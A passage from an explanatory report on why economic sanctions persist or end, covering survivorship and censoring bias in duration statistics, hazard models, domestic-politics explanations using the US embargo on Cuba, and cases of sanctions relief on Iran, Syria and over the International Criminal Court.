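| In force | 16 | 60 | 76 |

Suppose senders impose ten sanctions a year for 30 years, eight that last 2 years and two that last 30. The number in force equals the number imposed each year multiplied by how long they last, so at the end there are 8 × 2 = 16 short sanctions and 2 × 30 = 60 long ones. Long sanctions are only a fifth of those imposed but 79 percent of those in force, so anyone who looked at a list of current sanctions would conclude that sanctions normally last for decades. Yet senders have already ended 224 of the 300, or 75 percent, which happens to be close to the real figure in the 2023 dataset.

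The example also shows why a growing total is weak evidence that sanctions are permanent. Suppose senders now double the number of new sanctions to 20 a year, with the same mix of short and long. For two years they still lift only ten a year, because the sanctions that end in those years were imposed before the increase. The total rises from 76 to 96, and new sanctions outnumber lifted ones by two to one, although no sanction lasts longer than before. Yalcin and colleagues describe a similar pattern for 2021 to 2023, when senders imposed many new sanctions in response to the Russian invasion of Ukraine and other conflicts.

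The example shows only that the sanctions in force at one moment are a biased sample of all sanctions. Real sanctions can last any length of time, not just the two in the example, and a sender does not know in advance whether the one it is imposing will be short or long.

### The misleading average of 2.7 years

Studying only sanctions that have ended can make recent sanctions look shorter than they are. Felbermayr and colleagues report that ended sanctions from the 1950s had lasted more than 13 years on average, those from the 1960s nine years and those from the 2010s only 2.7 years. Much of this apparent fall may come from the method. The data stop in 2023, so a sanction imposed in 1955 had almost 70 years to end, and one imposed in 2015 had about eight. Any sanction from the 2010s that will last 20 years is still in force, so the average excludes it.

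In the invented example, sanctions last 7.6 years on average. A researcher who looked only at sanctions from the last ten years that had already ended would find an average of two years. Statisticians call this right-censoring, because the researcher knows when an unfinished sanction started but not when it will end. Including the unfinished sanctions, with their length so far, would help a little, but the average would still be too short.

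The GIGA averages of five to eight years have a similar weakness. About 15 percent of the sanctions in the 2019 data were still in force, so each will end up lasting longer than it had by 2018.

### The yearly chance that a sanction ends

Researchers deal with this problem by estimating a hazard, which is the chance that a sanction ends in a given year if it has survived until then. In its simplest form:

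h(t) = d(t) / n(t)

Here n(t) is the number of sanctions that reach their t-th year, and d(t) is the number that end during that year. If 50 sanctions reach their fourth year and 10 end during it, the hazard for the fourth year is 10/50, or 20 percent. Sanctions still in force count in n(t) for every year they have completed. A sanction that began in 2015 and still applies therefore adds to the evidence on the early years, and the researcher doesn't have to guess when it will end.

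A falling hazard does not by itself show that sanctions become harder to lift with age. In the invented example, eight of every ten sanctions end in their second year, a hazard of 80 percent, and then none end until the thirtieth. The hazard falls because the short sanctions drop out and leave only the long ones, although no sanction has become harder to lift. The same may happen with real sanctions if the easy disputes end early. Or age itself may make a sanction harder to lift, for instance because governments do not want to abandon a policy they have put so much into.

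Sanctions can end because the target complies or because the sender capitulates. *The termination of international sanctions* (Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest, 2020) uses a competing-risks model, which estimates a separate hazard for each outcome, and finds that different conditions make each more likely. A model with a single hazard would have hidden this difference.

Caetano and colleagues use a version of this model for data recorded year by year. In each year a sanction can do one of three things: stay in force, end in compliance or end in capitulation. The model first calculates a score for each exit:

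A = exp(γ₁(t) + x·β₁) for compliance

B = exp(γ₂(t) + x·β₂) for capitulation

The term γ(t) depends on how long the sanction has lasted. The letter x stands for its characteristics, such as its type, its goal and how democratic the target is, and β for the weight that the data give to each of them. The exponential function, exp, keeps both scores positive. The model then turns the scores into chances for that year:

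Compliance: h₁(t) = A / (1 + A + B)

Capitulation: h₂(t) = B / (1 + A + B)

The 1 in the denominator is the score for the sanction staying in force, so the three chances always add up to 100 percent. For example, with invented values of 0.15 for A and 0.10 for B, the denominator is 1.25. The sanction then has a 12 percent chance of ending in compliance that year, an 8 percent chance of ending in capitulation and an 80 percent chance of continuing.

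If those chances stayed the same every year, 60 percent of such sanctions would eventually end in compliance, because 12 is 60 percent of 12 plus 8. Now suppose the yearly chance that senders capitulate doubles to 16 percent, while the chance of compliance stays at 12. The share ending in compliance falls to 43 percent, although targets are no more stubborn than before. A low success rate can therefore partly reflect impatient senders. A sender that never gives up can also have a high success rate among its ended sanctions, because its failing sanctions remain in force and are not counted.

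Caetano and colleagues estimate that the chances of both kinds of ending tend to fall as a sanction gets older, though for many periods the differences are too small to be statistically reliable. They also find that sanctions begun between 1994 and 2000 were more likely to end, in either way, than those begun later. This finding is the reverse of what the 2.7-year average suggests, and it gives some support to the idea that sanctions have become harder to end, even though most of those in the sample did end.

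The model probably overstates how many abandoned sanctions would have worked if the sender had waited. It treats compliance and abandonment as independent, so that a sanction the sender is about to abandon would otherwise have been as likely to end in compliance as any similar one. But senders probably give up soonest on the targets that look least likely to yield.

### What "failing sanctions persist" can accurately mean

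Since 1990, governments have dropped at least 100 sanctions that had not worked in the GIGA data alone, so it is wrong to say that they rarely abandon failing sanctions. Failing sanctions do persist in the sense that many of the sanctions in force at a given time are old, and most of those that were going to produce quick concessions have already ended. A sanction that has run for ten years without result may also be more likely to persist than a new one, since its chance of ending in any one year appears to be lower than it was at the start.

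A better starting estimate is that a new sanction will probably end, quite possibly without the target giving way, but has a small chance of lasting for decades. That may be too optimistic for the most recent sanctions, because the GIGA data stop in 2018 and 95 percent of sanctions begun in the 2020s were still in force in 2023. But those sanctions were at most four years old, and even sanctions by regional organisations, which are the shortest on average, last about five years.

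## Why governments keep sanctions that are not working

Most explanations for why governments keep sanctions that are failing concern domestic politics in the country that imposes them. The explanations overlap, and the US embargo on Cuba fits nearly all of them. Twelve presidents have held office since the United States banned trade with Cuba in 1962. In November 2026 the Communist government was still in power and the United States was still adding sanctions.

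### Lifting a sanction can look like defeat

A leader who makes a public demand and then settles for nothing may lose support at home, a loss political scientists call an audience cost. *Ending Economic Sanctions* (Dorussen and Mo, 2001) models the ending of sanctions as part of the bargaining between sender and target. In the model, a government ties itself to domestic groups that care about the dispute and would punish a retreat. This gives the target more reason to believe that the sender will hold out, so the sender can get a better deal. But if the target refuses anyway, the same groups make it harder for the government to settle for less. Dorussen and Mo tested this on sanctions that began between 1914 and 1990 and found clear evidence that such commitments affect how long sanctions last.

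The finding does not prove that the commitments cause the delay. Leaders are most likely to bind themselves over issues that voters care about deeply, and sanctions over those issues might last a long time anyway. But other research also links long sanctions to domestic politics. Krustev and Morgan (2011), in *Ending Economic Coercion*, argue that bargaining between governments cannot explain the long cases and that changes in the ruling coalition cannot explain the very short ones. Grauvogel and Attia cite a study in which a change of leader in a non-democratic sender made lifting much more likely. A new leader is less bound by the old one's promises, although in a democracy the voters who wanted the sanction remain after an election.

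Lifting a sanction can also look like approval of the target. According to GIGA, President Trump saw lifting sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal as restoring normal relations with a rogue state, not just as economic relief. He later reimposed the sanctions.

For Cuba, the audience is mainly Cuban exiles, many of them voters in Florida, and their allies in Congress. GIGA attributes the persistence of the early sanctions largely to domestic calls for action. The timing of later relaxations fits that account. President Obama announced his opening to Cuba in December 2014, about six weeks after his last midterm elections. President Biden announced his main steps in January 2025, days before he left office. According to the Congressional Research Service, they included an order to rescind a list of restricted Cuban companies. The next administration soon reversed course. The European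 Union has no comparable group of voters, and it dropped its diplomatic sanctions on Cuba in 2008 although Washington wanted it to stay tough. Those sanctions were much milder than the embargo, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Some groups gain from the restriction

When a government shuts out a foreign supplier, that supplier's competitors can sell more or charge more. Economists use the word "rent" for income that exists only because a rule limits competition. The people who earn it have a reason to defend the rule. The government can gain their votes or donations even if the target never gives way, so it may prefer an unsuccessful sanction to none. Dorussen and Mo's model includes this possibility alongside audience costs.

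The Cuban embargo has benefited some groups. Before it, Cuba held a large quota in the protected US sugar market, and Washington reassigned that quota to other suppliers, including domestic growers. Title III of the 1996 Helms-Burton Act created another interested group by letting US nationals sue companies that use property the Cuban government confiscated from them. Biden moved to suspend that right in January 2025, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio withdrew the suspension on 31 January, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Cuba Policy*. Claimants would lose the right to sue if Congress repealed the act.

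The profits that some domestic groups make from sanctions probably explain only a small part of why the Cuba embargo persists. US farmers, airlines and hotel companies lose business because of the embargo, and they are at least as well organised as the groups that gain. Dorussen and Mo's result doesn't settle how much profit matters, because one domestic group can both profit from a sanction and punish a leader for lifting it. The profit explanation is weaker still where the best-organised industry loses from the restriction, as US chip makers do from limits on their sales to China.

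### Money already spent, and reputation

A sunk cost is something a decision-maker has already given up and cannot recover. It should not affect later decisions, but it often does. A government that has lost trade and spent diplomatic effort on a sanction can tell itself that lifting it would waste what it has already given up. Attia and Grauvogel find that sanctions last significantly longer when the sender invests in bodies to monitor them, such as expert panels and committees.

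Part of that link may exist because senders are more likely to set up a committee for a dispute they expect to be long. The finding also cannot explain why US sanctions last longest on average, since GIGA reports that the UN and regional organisations make most of these investments and that the United States rarely does.

Sanctions can create jobs in existing agencies. By September 2024, US agencies had committed about $164 million of emergency Ukraine funding to work on sanctions and export controls, according to *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. One State Department bureau used its share to hire more staff to identify Russian targets. Such staff are more likely to propose new sanctions than to recommend ending old ones. But the money was due to expire in September 2025, so this kind of bureaucracy can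 also shrink.

A government may also keep a failing sanction to protect its reputation, because if it gives up on one target, others may take its next threat less seriously. Peterson, in *Sending a Message*, notes that researchers often assumed this cost without testing it, and argues that the targets of US threats do look at what Washington did after earlier ones. However, his argument concerns threats that the sender never carried out. A government that has kept an embargo for 60 years has already shown that it can persist, so it is unclear how much credibility it would lose by stopping.

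### Sanctions cost the sender little

Governments must approve and budget for a military operation, but nobody has to approve funding for an embargo each year. As GIGA notes, the costs of sanctions are more indirect. Companies lose sales, and many of those losses never appear in government accounts.

A simple calculation shows how a small yearly cost and a large one-off penalty can combine to keep a useless sanction in place. Suppose a sanction costs the leader c each year and brings a yearly benefit b. Lifting it without a concession costs the leader L once, in lost votes or credibility. The leader gives next year's gains and losses a fraction δ of the weight of this year's. Keeping the sanction indefinitely is then worth (b − c) / (1 − δ), and lifting it is worth −L. The leader keeps the sanction if

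c < b + (1 − δ) × L

If a sanction brings no benefit (b = 0), L is 10 and δ is 0.95, the leader keeps it as long as it costs less than 0.5 a year. At 0.4 a year, it costs 20 over 50 years, twice the penalty for lifting it, but no leader during that time has a reason to lift it. A leader who expects to leave office soon may care less about the future. If that lowers δ to 0.75, the leader tolerates a cost of up to 2.5 a year.

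The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure votes and trade losses in the same units. The formula is useful mainly because it shows that a sanction may persist either because its benefit is real or because the political penalty for stopping is high. It also suggests that reducing the sender's losses from a sanction can prolong it. In 2000, for example, Congress allowed food sales to Cuba on restrictive terms, which gave farm exporters some of the trade they wanted and probably weakened one of the strongest lobbies for ending the embargo.

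The low cost of keeping the embargo helps explain why presidents left it alone in quiet years, but not why the Trump administration put so much effort into tightening it in 2026.

### Goals change while the sanction stays

Attia and Grauvogel also find that sanctions last significantly longer when the sender changes its goals. A new demand can replace one that the target has met or that no longer matters, so the sender never has to declare success or failure. The target also has less reason to concede, because it cannot be sure that a concession will end the sanction. Part of the statistical link may exist because senders have more time to change the goals of a longer sanction.

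In GIGA's data, more than a third of the documents that impose US sanctions contain no clear objective.

The goals of US sanctions on Cuba have drifted over six decades. Mondaq's *US Declares National Emergency on Cuba and Announces Tariff Framework* traces the embargo to Cuba's seizure of US-owned property. Rachel Alpert, a former State Department lawyer, describes the later laws in *Congress: Give the President Discretion to Remove the Cuba Embargo* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy Toward Cuba* (2026) and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's 'Maximum Pressure' Campaign on Cuba, Explained* describe the recent aims.

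| Period | What Washington did | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | Banned nearly all trade | Respond to the seizure of US property and to communism |
| 1992 and 1996 | Congress tightened the embargo, then wrote it into law | Bring about a democratic transition |
| 2014 to 2016 | Obama eased travel, payments and some investment | Normalise relations |
| First Trump term | Tightened the rules again | Improve human rights and end Cuban support for Venezuela's government |
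| 2026 | Threatened tariffs on Cuba's oil suppliers and blacklisted companies | Counter a declared security threat and open up the economy and politics |

The latest phase began on 29 January 2026, when Trump declared a national emergency over Cuba and set up a system of tariffs on countries that supply it with oil. He had already stopped oil shipments from Venezuela, Cuba's main supplier, after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The Council on Foreign Relations reported in March that US officials wanted political and economic liberalisation, possibly including the removal of Cuba's president, but that experts still found the goals unclear. In May another order added sanctions under the emergency powers act to the existing embargo, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Sanción tras sanción de EE.UU. a Cuba* (Romero Cuesta, 2026) counts nine rounds of sanctions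 between May and 22 August, covering 31 people and 49 companies.

Cuba passed sweeping reforms to encourage private investment, which the United States had demanded. AP's *Cuba says US sanctions are blocking its efforts to open the economy* (2026) reports the Cuban UN ambassador's complaint that the United States kept adding sanctions that obstructed this opening. His government has an obvious interest in that argument, and the reforms did not meet the US political demands. On 5 November the United States blacklisted more companies and ships, and the Treasury made foreign businesses in four sectors, including manufacturing and technology, liable to sanctions (DeCamp, *US Imposes New Sanctions on Cuba, Ramping Up Collective Punishment*, 2026).

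### Congress can take the decision away from the president

Once Congress has written a sanction into law, the House, the Senate and normally the president must all agree to repeal it. A minority that controls a committee or can hold up a vote may be able to block repeal.

Alpert explains how this happened with Cuba. The embargo began as executive action, and for three decades presidents could have ended it. In February 1996 Cuba shot down aircraft belonging to a US group of Cuban exiles. Congress responded with the Helms-Burton Act, which fixed the embargo in law as it stood on 1 March 1996. A president can suspend it only after reporting to Congress that Cuba has a transition government that excludes Fidel and Raúl Castro. Among other conditions, that government must have legalised political activity, released political prisoners and committed itself to free elections within 18 months.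 President Clinton signed the act but objected that it might impose "overly rigid constraints" on foreign policy. A law passed in 2000 also fixed the ban on tourism and gave the president no power to waive it.

The embargo laws limited the opening to Cuba that Obama began in 2014. His administration allowed more payments, flights and remittances, but it could not permit travel beyond the 12 categories that the law recognises. Individual Americans could therefore visit only if they followed a full-time programme of educational exchange. Obama's October 2016 directive on normalisation named the embargo laws as one of the greatest limits on his policy. Obama had made the opening through regulation, and Trump reversed much of it the same way.

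The law limits how far a president can loosen the embargo but not how far he can tighten it. Trump could on his own withdraw the measures he added under emergency powers in 2026, but the older embargo would remain. Alpert contrasts this with Venezuela, where sanctions rest on emergency powers and the administration relaxed some of them soon after Maduro's capture.

Congress can repeal sanctions it has written into law. In 2019 it passed the Caesar Act, which imposed wide-ranging sanctions on Syria, and it repealed the act in 2025, after Bashar al-Assad's government had fallen. Repeal is harder while the target's government survives. In 2026 Representative Jim McGovern and 17 co-sponsors introduced the *United States-Cuba Trade Act of 2026* to lift the embargo, and the House sent it to six committees. The statutes also do not explain why a president who wants stronger sanctions keeps the existing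 ones. They matter most when a president wants to ease sanctions, as Obama did.

### Jackson-Vanik outlived its purpose

The Jackson-Vanik amendment shows how a sanction can remain in law after the target has met the demand. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik added it to the Trade Act of 1974. It denied normal tariff treatment and US government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. Its main target was the Soviet Union, which made it hard for Jews to leave.

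The early effect of the Jackson-Vanik amendment is disputed. The Soviet government rejected its terms and abandoned a trade agreement with the United States in January 1975. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, rose to about 51,000 in 1979 and then fell below 1,000 a year in the mid-1980s. Emigration followed relations between Washington and Moscow at least as closely as it followed the law. By the early 1990s people could leave Russia freely, and in 1994 Clinton certified that the country fully complied.

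The law nevertheless applied to Russia until December 2012. Because the president had granted normal tariffs through waivers and then certification, the law cost American companies very little. Members of Congress could also use it in unrelated disputes, including one over Russian barriers to US poultry. The cost (c) rose suddenly when Russia joined the World Trade Organization in August 2012. While the law stood, American exporters could not be sure of the benefits that Russia had to give other members. Congress ended the law's application to Russia in the same act that imposed new sanctions on Russians implicated in the death of the lawyer Sergei Magnitsky and other human rights abuses. The new sanctions lowered L by letting members vote for repeal without seeming to reward Moscow.

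### Agencies rarely check whether sanctions achieve their goals

In 2019 the Government Accountability Office reported on how the Treasury, State and Commerce departments judge their sanctions. The central distinction in its report, *Economic Sanctions: Agencies Assess Impacts on Targets*, is between impact and effectiveness. Impact is what a sanction does to the target, such as reducing its trade. Effectiveness is how far the sanction achieves the policy goal, such as ending a nuclear programme.

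The three departments studied the impact of sanctions in some detail. Treasury's intelligence office had to assess each sanction before and after the department imposed it, and another office ranked the likely effect on possible targets as low, medium or high. But none of the departments had carried out its own assessment of whether a sanctions programme was achieving its broader goals, and no policy required one. Officials said that it was hard to separate the effect of sanctions from other causes, that goals often shifted and that reliable data were sometimes missing. They also said that the National Security Council discussed effectiveness with all the agencies.

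In 2025, GAO found much the same problem with the sanctions and export controls on Russia. The agencies had no clearly defined objectives with measurable targets, and GAO had to work out broad categories of objectives itself. It recommended that State, Treasury and Commerce set targets and measure progress towards them. Commerce and Treasury agreed and State partly agreed, but GAO still listed the recommendations as open in June 2026. Commerce is also responsible for controls on AI chips.

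Officials can continue a sanction without explaining why if nobody has to judge whether it is working. But better evaluation would probably have made little difference to the Cuban embargo. Its failure to bring democracy has been obvious for decades, and successive governments disagreed about what to do rather than about the result. Evaluation is likely to matter more for measures whose effects are hard to see, such as export controls meant to slow a rival's technology.

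### The target adapts

Long sanctions can also lead some people in the target country to prefer keeping them. When sanctions close normal trade routes, smugglers and well-connected officials take over the trade. They become richer and more powerful, which gives them a reason to oppose the concessions that would bring competitors back. The sender sees that the target will not yield and keeps the sanctions in place.

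ORF Middle East, a think tank, cites estimates that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, controls between a third and more than half of the country's economy. Smuggling brings the Guards and institutions linked to the Supreme Leader an estimated $12 billion a year. The think tank argues that the Guards grew because of the sanctions and would lose from a full reopening of the economy. In Syria, informal money-transfer networks replaced the banks, and their operators now have a reason to resist a return to regulated finance. The Syrian pound rose by about 25 percent in two days after Trump announced sanctions relief in May 2025, then fell back.

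This explanation may overstate the effect of sanctions. Armed groups with political connections can capture an economy without them, and nobody can observe how Iran would have developed if it had never faced them. The Guards' interests also did not prevent Iran from agreeing in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. People who profit from sanctions can therefore make a deal harder to reach without being able to veto it.

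Cuba adapted mainly by finding patrons. The Soviet bloc supported it during the first two decades of the embargo, and Venezuela became its main oil supplier in the early 2000s. Companies controlled by the Cuban military also grew powerful enough for Washington to single them out in its restrictions. The loss of Venezuelan oil in January 2026 did far more immediate damage than the embargo did in most earlier years. Cuba had three nationwide blackouts in March, and CBS News' *U.S. embargo, sanctions on Cuba impacting power supplies, access to medicine* found power cuts and obstacles to getting medicine in October.

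### The case for keeping a sanction that looks failed

A government may have good reasons to keep a sanction when the target has not met the government's stated demand, whereas the explanations so far involve mistakes or domestic politics. In the formula, b is larger than it looks when a government has such reasons.

One benefit of keeping sanctions is that they can deny the target resources. GAO found that export controls had made it harder, though not impossible, for Russia to obtain US military technology. Lifting those controls because the war continues would remove that obstacle. GAO also estimated that Russian growth in 2022 was about 6 percentage points lower than it might have been without that year's events, including the invasion and the sanctions, but it found no significant shortfall in 2023 or 2024.

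Deterrence is a second reason to keep a sanction that seems to be failing, though its effects are harder to see. CNAS (2019) argues that sanctions often have more potential to deter unwanted actions than to force a government to reverse a policy. The target may go no further than its present conduct, and other governments may decide not to imitate it. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, argues that senders consider future conflicts with the target as well as the immediate cost. A government that expects more disputes with a rival has a reason to accept that cost now, to avoid strengthening an opponent it will face again.

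The argument that keeping failed sanctions makes future threats credible gets its strongest support from Drezner's later finding that threats succeed more often than imposed sanctions. Threats work only if targets believe that the United States will impose the sanctions and keep them. If Washington dropped every sanction once the target had held out for a few years, later targets would have more reason to wait. On this view, keeping failed sanctions helps threats succeed elsewhere, and a list of current sanctions leaves out those successes. The argument is serious, but the evidence comes from economic and regulatory disputes and does not show whether ending an old, failed sanction weakens later threats.

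A government can also keep a sanction to trade for concessions later. Alpert notes that Venezuela and Belarus released political prisoners after the United States relaxed sanctions on certain activities and companies. The United States would have had less to offer if it had already lifted those sanctions for nothing. Circumstances can also change in the sender's favour after many years. Cuba confirmed talks with Washington in March 2026, after losing Venezuelan oil, and later passed its investment reforms. A defender of the embargo could reasonably say that keeping it for 60 years gave the United States leverage when Cuba lost its last major patron.

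Finally, a sanction may have prevented something worse. Without it, the target might have bought more weapons, or the sender's own public might have demanded military action. This claim is hard to refute because nobody can observe what would have happened without the sanction, so defenders can use it to justify any sanction, however long it has lasted.

The bargaining argument is weaker for Cuba than it appears. The new pressure in 2026 came mostly from the oil cut-off and new sanctions, so Washington might have had similar leverage without the old embargo. Sanctions also help in bargaining only if the sender can lift them. Under Helms-Burton, the president cannot offer to lift the embargo in return for a partial reform, however valuable, because the law requires a change of government first.

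### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Strategy and domestic politics can both keep a sanction in force for decades, but they lead to different predictions about what happens during that time.

| What to observe | If the sanction serves a strategy | If domestic politics or inertia sustains it |
|---|---|---|
| The target makes a partial concession | The sender offers some relief | The sender adds demands or does nothing |
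| The sender eases the sanction | The target's conduct or capability has changed | A new leader has taken office or an election has passed |
| Other senders face the same target | They mostly keep their sanctions too | Those without a domestic lobby drop theirs |
| Officials judge results | They set targets and compare results with them | They count new designations or judge nothing |
| The cost to the sender rises | The sender weighs it against a stated benefit | The sender lifts only when it can avoid blame |

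Each sign can mislead. A sender may withhold relief because it thinks a concession is a trick, and a government can have a sound strategy without writing it down. Several signs together are more convincing, especially if they come from cases that differ in only one respect. For example, researchers could compare sanctions that Congress wrote into law with similar ones that presidents could lift on their own, or check whether third countries took more risks after a sender abandoned a failed sanction.

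The Cuban record mostly fits an explanation based on domestic politics. US presidents eased sanctions most when they were not going to run again, the EU dropped its milder sanctions, and Cuba's economic reforms in 2026 brought no visible sanctions relief. The sanctions on Russia are harder to judge. They have constrained Russia, and European governments have kept their own in place, which fits a strategy of denial. But US agencies had not set targets that would show how much constraint they wanted, or the minimum that would justify the cost.

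## What leads governments to lift or change sanctions

Domestic politics plays a large part both in keeping failing sanctions in place and in ending them. Old sanctions often end after a change of government or alliances, when the evidence of failure may already be years old. Governments can try to give that evidence more weight by writing an expiry date, a review provision or a termination requirement into a sanction. There is little research on these clauses, and it consistently supports only the termination requirement.

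### Bargaining ends sanctions early and domestic change ends them late

Researchers have offered two main accounts of why sanctions end. In one, sender and target bargain until they find terms both accept. In the other, a new coalition of interests comes to power on either side and sees the sanction differently. Krustev and Morgan argue that bargaining matters most at the start, and that changes of coalition matter more with each year the sanction continues. Their tests supported both accounts.

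This pattern likely arises because bargaining reveals information. In the first year or two, each side learns how much the other will bear. If they have not reached a deal by then, neither learns much from another year of the same pressure, and something outside the negotiation has to change. By the tenth year everyone knows that the target refuses, so the refusal alone is unlikely to prompt a decision.

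Other work casts doubt on the bargaining account. Morgan and Kobayashi tested predictions from the Morgan and Miers model, in which sender and target each act on what they expect the other to do. They found no support for the predictions, and their results suggest that senders and targets pay little attention to each other. Morgan helped to develop the model, so he had no obvious reason to want it to fail. The result doesn't rule out every kind of bargaining, but short sanctions may have ended quickly simply because the disputes behind them were easy to settle.

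### What predicts compliance and what predicts capitulation

Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest of GIGA used the competing-risks method to study target compliance and sender capitulation separately. Targets were significantly more likely to comply if their economies were weak and their politics volatile. Senders were more likely to capitulate after a change of leader or if they were politically aligned with the target.

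The finding on leaders conflicts with *Political Institutions, Coercive Diplomacy, and the Duration of Economic Sanctions* (McGillivray and Stam, 2004), which studied 47 sanctions and found that a change of leader affected their duration only in non-democratic states. Most of the sanctions in the GIGA study came from democracies. One possible explanation is that the 2004 study treated all endings as one kind. If new democratic leaders are more likely to abandon a sanction but no more likely to win concessions, combining the two endings could easily hide the effect, especially with only 47 cases.

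Caetano and colleagues add the type of sanction, its goal and more details about the target. The table shows the direction of their main results.

| Factor | Target compliance | Sender capitulation |
|---|---|---|
| Financial sanctions | More likely | No clear effect |
| Trade sanctions | More likely, but less so than with financial ones | More likely |
| Travel sanctions alone | No clear effect | More likely |
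| Goal of promoting democracy | More likely | No clear effect |
| Goal of regime change or fighting terrorism | Less likely | No clear effect |
| Goal of promoting human rights | No clear effect | More likely |
| Coups in the target | More likely | No clear effect |
| More democratic target | More likely | Less likely |
| Richer target | No clear effect | Less likely |
| Target more open to global exchange | No clear effect | More likely |
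| United States as sender | Less likely | Less likely |

The table follows the paper's results and conclusion, which say that senders are less likely to capitulate to democratic targets, although the abstract says the reverse. Openness in the table is a score for the target's policies and institutions, such as whether its laws make international exchange easy. Felbermayr and colleagues summarise it as trade openness, but it does not measure how much a country actually trades. Caetano and colleagues suggest that senders capitulate to open countries because these countries have a better international reputation and can find other partners more easily.

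Sanctions that cost the sender more should be easier to abandon, and the result for trade sanctions fits that idea. Felbermayr and colleagues similarly report that senders are less likely to lift financial and travel sanctions, possibly because these cost them so little. Caetano and colleagues, by contrast, find that travel sanctions end in capitulation more often. The difference may come from timing, since financial and travel measures make up a large share of recent sanctions, most of which have not had time to end.

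### Few of these causes depend on whether the sanction works

A useful test for each cause is whether it would operate in the same way if the sanction had no effect at all.

The target's economic weakness comes closest to being evidence of a sanction's effect, because the sanction may have caused some of it. But a fall in the oil price can weaken an economy just as badly. Political volatility is weaker evidence, since a new government may drop its predecessor's policy for its own reasons. The link between volatility and the end of sanctions may also be partly circular, because Caetano and colleagues measure volatility by counting coups, which are themselves a common reason for sanctions. A high count may therefore pick out sanctions that tend to end quickly anyway, such as those of the African Union.

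Senders capitulate for reasons that have even less to do with whether the sanctions are working. A sender can become friendlier with a target because it needs an ally or a supplier. Rising costs at home can also lead a government to give in, but they are evidence only of how much the sanctions hurt its own economy. After the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, for example, the American Chamber of Commerce argued that US sanctions on China were severely damaging American industries, according to GIGA. That argument would have been just as strong if the sanctions had been changing Chinese policy.

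GIGA found that senders removed measures gradually in more than 43 percent of cases, which gives them many chances to respond to the target's behavior. Motives also differ within a single sender. When the EU shortened its list of sanctioned Zimbabweans between 2010 and 2014, the Netherlands was responding to evidence of modest political reforms, which it wanted to reward. Belgium wanted diamond companies off the list for its own commercial interests, and Britain wanted to keep the sanctions to condemn continuing abuses.

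A change of leader is harder to classify. New leaders do not take office because a sanction has failed, but they may be the first in years who can act on the failure without admitting a mistake. Sanctions tied to the International Criminal Court, on Iran and on Syria each ended or eased after a change of government in the sanctioning or the target country, and evidence played a different part in each case.

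### The International Criminal Court sanctions

Many targets of the 2003 sanctions were prosperous democracies that the United States had little other reason to punish. The sanctions lasted more than six years. President Obama then lifted them, even though the targets had still not exempted Americans from the court.

The change of president explains when the policy ended, but evidence had begun to influence it earlier. US military commanders had told Congress that cutting off training for Latin American officers was reducing US influence in the region, and in 2006 President Bush waived that restriction for 21 countries. The government that had imposed the policy softened it when its own officials reported harm to the United States, but only the next government dropped it. It was also clear without a study that the remaining countries were refusing to sign.

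### Iran, where relief followed evidence and reimposition did not

The nuclear sanctions on Iran are the best example of relief that followed a change in the target's conduct. Under the 2015 deal, Iran agreed to eliminate its stockpile of medium-enriched uranium and allow regular inspections. Once it had taken the agreed steps, the EU, the UN and the United States lifted their nuclear-related sanctions. Inspectors could count centrifuges and weigh uranium, so all sides had the same facts about Iran's compliance.

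The governments sanctioning Iran judged the facts differently. The EU eased its sanctions step by step as the nuclear talks advanced, while Republicans in Congress thought Iran's concessions too small to deserve relief. US policy then changed with the president. Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal in 2018 and restored US sanctions, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits.

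*Ending Economic Coercion and the Consequences of Sanctions Removal* (Cilizoglu, 2018) found that senders reimpose sanctions mainly because of their own domestic politics, and not always because of something the target has done since the sanctions were lifted. It also found that sanctions are more likely to end if the sender can verify the target's compliance, but only if the target finds the promised relief attractive. Companies from the sender country invest more in a formerly sanctioned country only if both governments credibly assure them that the sanctions will not return. Together, these findings suggest that each reimposition makes the next deal harder, because companies stay away and the target gains less from complying.

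UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 through a "snapback" procedure, and the Security Council remains divided over them. In mid-June 2026, the United States and Iran agreed to a memorandum that ended more than three months of war and opened 60 days of talks, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026). AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reported that Iran would have to at least dilute its enriched uranium, and that the United States would waive its sanctions without permanently ending them.

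On 22 June Washington announced a 60-day reprieve from sanctions on Iran. It could bring Tehran billions of dollars, but few companies will build a factory on the basis of such a short waiver. Removing more than four decades of restrictions could take years, according to *Analysis-Undoing the 'tangled nest' of Iran sanctions won't be easy or quick* (Shalal and Gardner, 2026). Some of the sanctions are in statute, so Congress would have to repeal or amend them (The Business Times, *‘Tangled nest’*, 2026).

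The sanctions were not the only reason for the memorandum. Iran had just fought a war, and the United States wanted the Strait of Hormuz reopened.

### Syria, where the target disappeared

Rebels overthrew Syria's Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Trump announced sanctions relief in May 2025, the EU lifted its economic sanctions the same month, and Congress repealed the Caesar Act that December.

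Neither compliance nor capitulation describes this case well, because Assad never met the demands and the senders did not give in to him. They lifted the sanctions after his government fell. Sanctions probably weakened that government by impoverishing the state and its army, but the rebels also attacked when Assad's allies, Russia and the Lebanese movement Hezbollah, were too stretched to save him. The decision to lift the sanctions is therefore weak evidence of whether they worked.

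The senders did not wait for the new government to meet the old demands either. Its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, had commanded an armed group with roots in al-Qaeda, and until December 2024 the United States had offered a reward for information about him. He had not held free elections when Trump announced the relief. The main reason the sanctions ended quickly was that Western and Gulf governments wanted Syria's new government to succeed, which matches GIGA's finding on political alignment.

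### Three clauses that can force a decision

In most of these cases, the sender reconsidered when it had a political reason to. Governments can also decide in advance when they will reconsider, through three kinds of clause. A sanction with an expiry date ends unless the government renews it, while one with a review provision stays in force unless the government acts to change it. A termination requirement makes lifting the sanction depend on what the target does.

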